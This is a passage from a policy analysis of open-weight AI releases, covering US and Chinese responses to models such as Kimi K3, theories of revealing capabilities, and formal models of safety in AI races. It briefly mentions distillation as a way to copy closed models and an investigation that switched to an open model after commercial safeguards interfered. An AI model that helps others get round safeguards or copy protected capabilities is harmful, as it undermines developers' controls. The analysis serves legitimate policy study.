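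A ban would also have drawbacks for American companies. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had built its latest product on one of Moonshot's open models, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial AI tools, but their safeguards interfered, according to The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The strongest American open model was still nearly six months behind the frontier in December 2026, so a ban would have forced companies that need open weights to use a weaker model.

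In late July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The letter does not mention China. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* notes that most of the large companies behind it have a business interest in open models, which Microsoft and Google sell through their cloud services. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, and an Axios source said that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. OpenAI's signature seems inconsistent with that account, though a company could sign the letter and still lobby for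 a ban.

The New York Times reported that the administration had considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open models but had backed off for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The voluntary AI framework that the White House completed around the beginning of August lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. It explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration was still far from deciding what to do about Chinese open models.

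### Which measures the releases caused

A measure that follows a release may have been coming anyway. The dates rule out some causes and make others doubtful.

| Measure | Date | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | Issued, later rescinded | A week before R1 |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Adopted | Six months after R1 |
| Limits on Chinese open models | 2025 | Considered and dropped | After R1; discussed again after Kimi K3 |
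| Easier licensing for some chips sold to China | January 2026 | Adopted | A year after R1 |
| White House memo on distillation | 23 April 2026 | Issued | A day before V4 |
| Sanctions and Entity List designations over distillation | July 2026 | Threatened | The week after Kimi K3 |
| AI framework | August 2026 | Voluntary, for closed models | Three weeks after Kimi K3 |
| Rule on renting chips abroad | 19 November 2026 | In force | Four months after Kimi K3 |

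The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule a week before R1's release (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). The rule tightened controls on chip exports worldwide and restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the estimated number used to train V3. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Trump had ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, three days after R1's release but four days before the market fell. R1 may have influenced the plan's contents, but it is unlikely to be the reason Trump ordered it.

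The campaign against distillation also began before the release of Kimi K3, which made it famous. The April memo accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. A bill against distillation was already before the House. Chan doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing planned for mid-May. Kimi K3 probably led to the public accusations against Moonshot and to Bessent's threats, which came within about a week of its launch. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that by then the Commerce Department was also formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese firms.

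Kimi K3 may not have prompted the November rule, because Washington was already looking at remote access to chips. Republican congressman Michael Lawler had introduced a bill on the subject in 2025, and the House had passed it. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* reports that officials had spent months examining how Chinese firms got chips through subsidiaries abroad. The law firm Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). The rule does have a possible link to Moonshot, since it singles out five countries including Thailand, where Kratsios had accused the company of using Nvidia chips.

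A scandal explains the rule's timing better than Kimi K3 does. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of sending Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The announcement from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), even says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Kimi K3 may have added to the pressure for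 a rule, but the government would probably have issued one without it.

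## Why a country would show its best model or hold it back

Kimi K3 brought China a lot of admiration, and about a week later American officials were threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions. A government that shows a rival its strength gains influence, but it may also provoke the rival into countering it. Governments have long faced this trade-off with secret weapons. Political scientists have studied when revealing one is worthwhile, and some of their reasoning applies to AI.

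### When states reveal secret weapons

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study "clandestine capabilities", which, unlike tanks, lose much of their value once an enemy understands them. For example, in the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union could counter this by making its submarines quieter, so American leaders kept the ability secret until a spy ring betrayed it. The United States then needed years to recover part of what it had lost, as Green and Long recount in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017).

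Secrecy also has a drawback, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states still have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think this is less true in long peacetime rivalries, where a state may gain more by impressing its rival with a capability than it would lose on the battlefield by revealing it. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if the state could replace it, and if the rival would have trouble countering it.

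In the early 1980s, the United States hid one capability and revealed another. According to East German intelligence sources, it developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It kept the programme secret because it had no substitute and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, the Reagan administration released its recordings of Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their radios and codes.

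These cases fit the theory well, but they involve secret capabilities that eventually became known, and nobody can check the theory against capabilities that are still hidden.

A state might also reveal a capability to make a rival react. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) argues that the United States could show new technology to push China or Russia into spending money on defences. He would first ask how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy is likely to respond, how quickly and at what cost it could counter the capability, and how soon the United States could take the next step. He also suggests showing off obsolete projects and technological dead ends, or hinting at weapons that may not exist.

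Publishing a model's weights proves that the model exists, which hinting at it does not, but a company can easily publish an old model. Mahnken's question about the next step also matters a good deal in AI. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, so it gives up less by publishing one than a company that would need years to replace it.

### Handing over the capability

Most of an AI model's abilities do not depend on secrecy. A model that writes good software will write equally good software after a rival has tested it. Hacking is the main exception. An attack through an unknown flaw works only until someone fixes the flaw, and a rival with a copy of the model can use it to search its own software for the same flaws. A government that wanted to use a model for spying would therefore have the reason for secrecy that Green and Long describe.

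For other abilities, a rival cannot make the released model worse, but it can try to slow the development of the next one. The United States can restrict the chips that Chinese companies buy or rent, and American companies can make their models harder to distil. China cannot easily replace what it would lose. People who work with Huawei's AI chips described them as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes from July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. By Green and Long's reasoning, this dependence is a reason to hide progress. However, the United States began restricting chips more than two years before R1, so China would not have escaped the restrictions by publishing nothing.

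A state also keeps the weapon it displays, such as a new aircraft flown at an air show. James Holmes, a naval strategist who reviewed Green and Long's article, points out that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. For example, it might show that a missile can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the missile's technical details secret (Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*). An AI company can do much the same by selling access to a model through a service. If it publishes the weights, any foreign government can download a working copy.

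*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between two critics and Green and Long, discusses the risk that technology will spread when a state reveals a clandestine capability. For most weapons this is only a risk, because foreign engineers who have seen a weapon still have to build it. Releasing a model's weights makes the spread certain, because anyone who downloads them has the model as soon as the download finishes. Recipients still cannot simply repeat the developer's work to make the model's successor, because they lack most of the training data and code.

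A country gives away less by publishing its best model when it is behind. American laboratories already had better models than Kimi K3 when Moonshot published it, so they gained some engineering ideas but little new capability. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, China would have had its hacking ability immediately, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If China took the lead, its open releases would give the United States capability it lacked, and Beijing might be less willing to publish.

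Green and Long's theory is about governments, but companies make most decisions about AI releases. Moonshot has to think about its customers and investors. It has less reason to consider whether a release will lead Washington to restrict other Chinese companies, or whether criminals will use the model against Chinese hospitals. It also does not get most of the prestige that a strong model brings to China. Companies may therefore publish more or less than their government would like.

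### What openness does for China

R1 showed that China was not as far behind as the world thought, and Webster suspects that many Chinese officials were surprised too. He lists other gains. Developers around the world now build on Chinese models, particularly Alibaba's Qwen, and some may later buy Chinese cloud services. Start-ups that publish good models attract investors and staff more easily. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which may please Chinese officials who resent the chip controls.

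Open release suits companies that are short of chips. A start-up without enough chips to both serve millions of users and train its next model can let other companies run the current one. *Weekly Review 34/2026*, from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), says that many Chinese developers, with limited access to chips and financing, have kept their models open to gain users.

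Many of those users are abroad. Alvin Graylin, a contributor to the Shanghai notes, reports that people in China pay little for text-based AI and that Chinese laboratories get a growing share of their revenue from other countries. A ban on foreign access would therefore hurt these laboratories badly. DeepSeek is an exception. Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support.

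Open release has a commercial drawback, since anyone can host the model and keep the income. Alibaba seems to have had this in mind earlier in 2026, when it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is business strategy, since Alibaba has a large cloud division that can serve the model itself and sell customers other services. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin the same thing and said the government was not pressing them to close their models. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top "Max" models and followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

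Alibaba's quick return to open release after closing Qwen 3.6 suggests that the company was trying out ways to make money. Foreign analysts could easily have read the closing as a sign that Beijing was ending open release.

The most serious risk of open release for the Chinese government is cyberattacks. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) points out that if a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. They could also use it to attack other countries, which might then blame China for releasing it.

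### Beijing's attempts to draw a line

China's Ministry of Commerce met with Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, says the talks covered both closed and open models. One of the three said officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security crimes and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Any limits might apply only to future models.

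The talks followed other steps to keep Chinese AI in the country. In April, China ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Officials were also very worried that the United States might use Mythos against China.

Chinese legal scholars had already sketched a possible system at a meeting in May. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed three tiers:

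- Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice.
- More advanced technology would need a security review.
- Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only within China.

At the time, regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before its release, according to Trivium China. Webster is sure the government could still have stopped one, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

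#### Xi's speech

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a speech opening the Shanghai conference. Webster thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness with control, and he disagrees with some foreign observers who took the speech as a firm commitment to open weights. Openness was the first of four principles in the speech, and security and control came second. The Chinese phrase for "open source and openness" also appeared in a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, so it covers more than open weights.

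Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Shanghai notes, differs from Webster mostly in emphasis. She sees a stronger commitment to openness, arguing that it has become a long-term strategy through which China hopes to win users and influence while the United States tries to protect its technical lead. But she defines openness broadly, to include sharing knowledge and infrastructure, and she too expects the government to ban some clear dangers and sort models by risk.

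Webster also considers what might make Beijing close its models. He doubts that it fears dissidents using AI, since anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that AI could help create a biological weapon would be more likely to change its mind. Even then, officials could require safeguards instead of banning open release. Several Chinese experts told him that China has time to decide because it is slightly behind the United States, which will probably run into any new danger first.

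This argument weakens as China catches up. If Chinese models are only two or three months behind, officials may have to decide whether to allow a release before anyone knows how the equivalent American model has turned out.

#### The October draft

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the change as routine for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it.

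Beijing's draft export rules would still let foreigners use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad. Open-source exports would get a simplified licence, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

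On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that, under the draft, companies could not export models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size. The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world.

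Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size threshold, as Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 would be with about three trillion. DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion, is below it but could still qualify if it ranked in the top ten. The compute threshold matters less for now. Even if Moonshot pretrained Kimi K3 on as much text as Kimi K2, it used only about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations.

So far the proposal has not stopped open releases. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, and the CCTV-linked account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gained the right to publish and license their models abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, although that model builds on Kimi K3 and is presumably just as large. The ministries took comments until 15 November and had apparently not issued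 final rules by early December.

In July, Graylin offered three explanations for the contrast between the reported talks and the laboratories' confidence. The laboratories might not have known about the plans, officials might have disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft fits the last explanation best. Like the scholars' tiers, it leaves most technology free to export and bans a few categories outright. But Webster's question remains open, because much will depend on how often officials refuse a licence for a model in the top ten.

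If China often refused licences for open release, foreign governments would learn less about its AI. They could still test a top model as paying customers if the company offered it abroad, within the usual limits of a hosted service. They might also misread a missing release, because they couldn't tell from outside whether a company had been refused a licence or had decided to keep its model closed for profit.

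### The American case for staying closed

American laboratories have both strategic and commercial reasons to keep their best models closed. Keeping the weights private denies a rival the capability and most of the information about how the developer built it. This matters more for American models than for Chinese ones because the United States is ahead.

The American government briefly tried to restrict Anthropic's models much more tightly. On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for a 30-day test of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a safer relative of Mythos, without submitting it for the test, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on China. The Commerce Department responded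 by barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models.

Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models, Fable and Mythos, for everyone. The department withdrew the controls after about three weeks of consultations. Fable returned to the public with new safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

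The controls showed how hard it is to give a model to one's own citizens while keeping it from foreigners. FDD argues that such sudden reversals damage trust and have driven more American companies to Chinese models. FDD would prefer a standard way to share advanced models with allies.

China learned about Mythos even though Anthropic restricted access to it. Anthropic announced the model in April and described what it could do, which was enough to alarm the Chinese authorities. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said publicly that China needed to develop its own Mythos. This fits Mahnken's pattern, since a rival learned of a capability and began working on a response. However, Anthropic announced the model because it wanted the organisations that maintain important software to find and fix flaws before attackers did.

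Anthropic could have kept more from China by telling no one about Mythos, but recruiting those organisations would then have been harder. Complete secrecy also has other drawbacks. Holmes warns that a secret weapon may perform badly if its users never get to practise with it under realistic conditions. Similarly, a laboratory that lets nobody outside use its model will miss faults that customers would have found, and it earns nothing directly from the model.

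Offering a model only as a closed service slows competitors down but does not stop them from copying its capability, because they can still distil it. Distillation takes effort and gives only an imperfect copy.

### Whom withholding slows down

Withholding a model also delays people the developer would like to help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a service or using a foreign model. Defenders, such as the many people who maintain software, can also look for one but usually have fewer ways to get it. Opportunistic attackers have little chance of finding one.

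Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the developer publishes the model, the group has it for certain. Publication therefore raises the group's expected capability at that date by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. With Commey's starting values of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, publication adds these shares of the model's full usefulness:

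| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model hurts defenders more than adversaries. Hugging Face was one such defender in July, when safeguards on commercial tools hampered its investigation and it turned to GLM-5.2.

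But the table also supports the main argument against publication, which is that opportunistic attackers gain the most. Commey stresses that his result does not show that publishing is better. In a fuller version, he compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the range of values he allows. He also assumed the rates rather than estimating them from data.

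China seems to have found a substitute for Mythos's hacking ability faster than Commey's average adversary would. If GLM-5.3 was comparable, China had a substitute about four months after Anthropic's announcement, which implies a rate of three per year. At that rate, publishing Mythos would have added only about 5% to China's expected capability a year later, and withholding it would have mattered almost entirely in the first few months. This is a single case, and a different ability might take much longer to match.

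Those months can still help if defenders use them. Suppose the partners who received Mythos needed three months on average to find and fix their flaws, a rate of 4 per year, and an adversary needed four months on average to find a substitute, a rate of 3 per year. If the model stayed private, a typical partner's chance of finishing first would be 4 ÷ (4 + 3), or 57%. Against Commey's slower adversary, it would be 81%. Keeping a model private for longer does little good once the adversary has an equivalent, so a government should focus on speeding up the repairs.

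The same reasoning helps explain why Beijing has tolerated open release. The American government already has access to better models than China's, so Kimi K3 gives it hardly anything it could use against China. Criminals and weaker states gain more, but Webster notes that they would need skilled people and a lot of computing power to do serious damage. He doubts that officials can easily say which new ability would make China noticeably less safe.

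### Countries with something to prove

The United States and China do not need to show that they can build large AI models, but smaller countries may. Even a model well behind the frontier can give observers new information about a smaller country's ability. Someone who was unsure whether anyone in the United Arab Emirates could train a language model would learn a lot from a decent one released there.

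The UAE's Falcon models focus on Arabic and regional uses, and some run on small devices. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* says Falcon offers governments in the Middle East an alternative to American and Chinese products. France's Mistral publishes open-weight models that European companies can use without handing their data to American companies. South Korea's Naver built HyperCLOVA X for the Korean market.

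Proving national ability may be only a welcome side effect of pursuing these practical purposes, but the proof is also useful. A government with a usable domestic model can bargain harder with foreign suppliers because it has an alternative if they raise prices or cut off access. The model only has to be good enough for ordinary work, not the best in the world, but the country must be able to maintain and improve it alone.

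A high score can be weaker evidence of a country's capability than it looks. The Japanese company Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra system can match Mythos by using American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. If so, Sakana is skilled at combining models. But the system's performance would probably suffer if the American companies withdrew their models, so it is little evidence that Japan could build a comparable model itself. A weaker model that a Japanese team had trained from scratch would be better evidence.

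A small country that wants to prove its independence also has to show that it did not just retrain someone else's open model. It can publish the training data and code, and copies of the model saved during training, so that others can follow how the model developed. Weights alone are weaker evidence, but outsiders can compare them with the weights of earlier open models to look for signs of copying, which they cannot do if the model is available only as a paid service.

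## Whether knowing a rival's level makes a race safer

A rival can tell from an open release roughly how close its competitor is. If both are developing a technology that could cause a disaster, knowing this might calm them or make them hurry. In two closely related mathematical models of this question, developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the older model, developers who know more about one another usually run a more dangerous race. The newer model adds luck, and in it this knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when a developer with a small lead is very likely to win.

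### When the leader always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, x, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

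A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − η, where η is the enmity between teams. At η = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it would then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − η)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

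s − Δ > (1 − η)s, or s > Δ/η

So the leader chooses s = Δ/η, the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the other team to overtake it, or full safety if Δ is larger than η. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions. With η = 1, a lead of Δ = 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 lowers that chance to 20%.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one takes more risks. With two teams, each chooses a safety level s = x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, where x is its own capability. The stronger team still wins, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also be reckless if they are close in capability.

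The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with η = 1. A higher μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. But they also found that public information can be safer than private when enmity and μ are both low. With both at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

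### When luck matters

The better-prepared side does not always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let two states compete on performance, k = x − s, but made the result uncertain. State i beats state j with probability

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins with probability 0.55 at m = 1, 0.73 at m = 5 and 0.88 at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the older model.

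Decisiveness determines whether cutting corners pays. Suppose two equally capable states both take full precautions, with η = 0.9. Each has a 50% chance of winning 1 and a 50% chance of getting 0.1, so it expects 0.55. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.8, it gains a lead of 0.2. At m = 1 it then expects

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 0.48

which is worse than before. At m = 10 it expects

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 ≈ 0.72

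which is better, so it cuts corners, and its rival has the same reason to do so. For equally capable states the cutting stops at s = 2/(ηm), or at full safety if that number is above 1. At m = 10 this leaves a safety level of only 0.22.

Solving the same equations for equal states and for states that are far apart, again with η = 0.9, gives these chances of disaster when capabilities are public:

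| Decisiveness, m | Equal capability | One state ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

Learning a rival's level can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are close in capability cut safety sharply if the race is decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, mainly because the leader can be careful and still probably win. The weaker state still cuts safety, but it wins only 10 to 20% of the time.

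Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness (m) is high. In their simulation with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous when m is above about 6. Even then, the difference can be small. With the same values of η and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the limit of very high m give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private. Decisiveness affects the risk much more than the type of information does, since states take no risks when m is close to zero.

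Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, for example because both states test the technology. These races are more dangerous because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care. AI resembles this kind of race more than one in which only the winner's precautions matter, since a laboratory in second place also releases its models.

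### Examples from earlier races

The same paper illustrates the two effects with historical cases. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it had a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but then sped it up. A launch attempt failed in December 1957, and another succeeded about two months later. Most countries that have signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

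Secrecy about capabilities has had different effects on arms races. The United States built missiles quickly because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

These cases show that the effects are possible, but they are weak support for the model because they were chosen to illustrate it. The space race carried little risk of a disaster affecting other countries. South Africa is also an odd example of a close rival because it was never likely to overtake either superpower.

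The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would take. The United States then spent heavily and carried out its first test, although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

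### What changes when the information is an open release

In both models, states with public information know each other's capability exactly. A release gives only a noisy minimum. When a Chinese company publishes a strong AI model, Americans learn that China is at least that close, but no release can prove that China is far behind. Strong releases therefore tend to reveal that a rival is close, which is the more dangerous thing to learn. An unimpressive release can still be reassuring if observers believe that the company has published roughly its best work, as many did with DeepSeek V4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a newer model of competition between states, leaves each side's uncertainty about the gap to future research.

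The models also treat capability as fixed, but releasing weights gives some of the publisher's capability to others. If the publisher is behind, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3, the leader gains little, but companies further back can catch up with the publisher. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger number of close competitors makes the race more dangerous. With public information and η and μ both equal to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

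Publishing would narrow the leader's lead, which is dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when the race is decisive. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, concludes that between very hostile rivals, the danger to everyone falls if a state that is slightly behind catches up, because it may otherwise gamble on a risky technology to get ahead. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether sharing capability makes rivals more careful.

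Much depends on how decisive the AI race is (m), which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when developers are improving an existing technology and know how extra effort turns into results. They also expect states that foresee rapid progress to believe m is high. By these standards, m has probably risen since 2023, when their paper cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. But competitors have repeatedly matched leading models within months, so a small lead has not yet given any company a permanent victory. Competition over today's products looks less decisive than a race to build a system that could rapidly improve itself would be.

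Emery-Xu and colleagues point out in their plain-language summary that leading laboratories published their results and still invested substantially in safety, contrary to what the older model would predict. They also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

### Whether laboratories changed pace after R1

The best-known evidence that a release made a competitor hurry is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares crashed, he called DeepSeek's R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and added that "we will pull up some releases", as The Hill reported. Silicon UK took this to mean that OpenAI would bring some releases forward (*OpenAI's Altman Promises 'Much Better' Models After DeepSeek Reveal*).

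This is good evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's plans, because Altman made the connection himself, but it is weak evidence of a more dangerous race. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* noted that OpenAI had unveiled its o3 model before R1 came out. A company can release a finished model sooner without developing the next one any faster. It might shorten its safety tests to get the model out earlier, but Altman's post doesn't mention tests.

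R1 also seems to have changed what OpenAI published. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a new open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). He later acknowledged that Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi K2, had influenced the decision to publish the weights of two gpt-oss models (NDTV, *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*).

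But in July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of those weights for a second time, indefinitely, to run more safety tests. Altman explained that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out (Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025)). Competition from open Chinese models had pushed OpenAI towards a riskier kind of release, but it still accepted a delay for testing. This is a single case, and the model was weaker than OpenAI's best, so the delay may have done the company little harm.

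### After Kimi K3

American companies made several quick moves after Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026:

- Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions from 20 July, having planned to remove it.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, at half the price of Fable 5.
- OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% on 30 July, according to IntuitionLabs.

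Most of these moves have likely causes other than Kimi K3, although the timing suggests a reaction to it. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the subscription change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps, to a lesser extent, to Kimi K3. Anthropic could not have trained Opus 5 in eight days. Opus 5 was the company's fourth model in under two months, according to The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*, so Anthropic was already releasing models quickly.

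The price cuts have the strongest link to Chinese competition. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that American laboratories were releasing cheaper models to keep customers who were switching to Moonshot, DeepSeek and others. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already considering large price cuts five weeks before Kimi K3 because it expected Anthropic to make them. Kimi K3 probably intensified a price war that had other causes.

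The race models also don't address price cuts, which a company can make without taking fewer precautions. Anthropic still recommended the older Fable 5 for the most demanding projects (Fortune (2026)), so Opus 5 was more a cheaper alternative than an attempt to advance the frontier. Anthropic's safety audit rated Opus 5 its least deceptive model. The company was assessing its own product, but the audit gives no sign that it had relaxed its standards.

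The political reaction came closer to what the race models predict. David Sacks, for example, used Kimi K3 to argue against government approval of new AI models, but he had opposed such approval for years.

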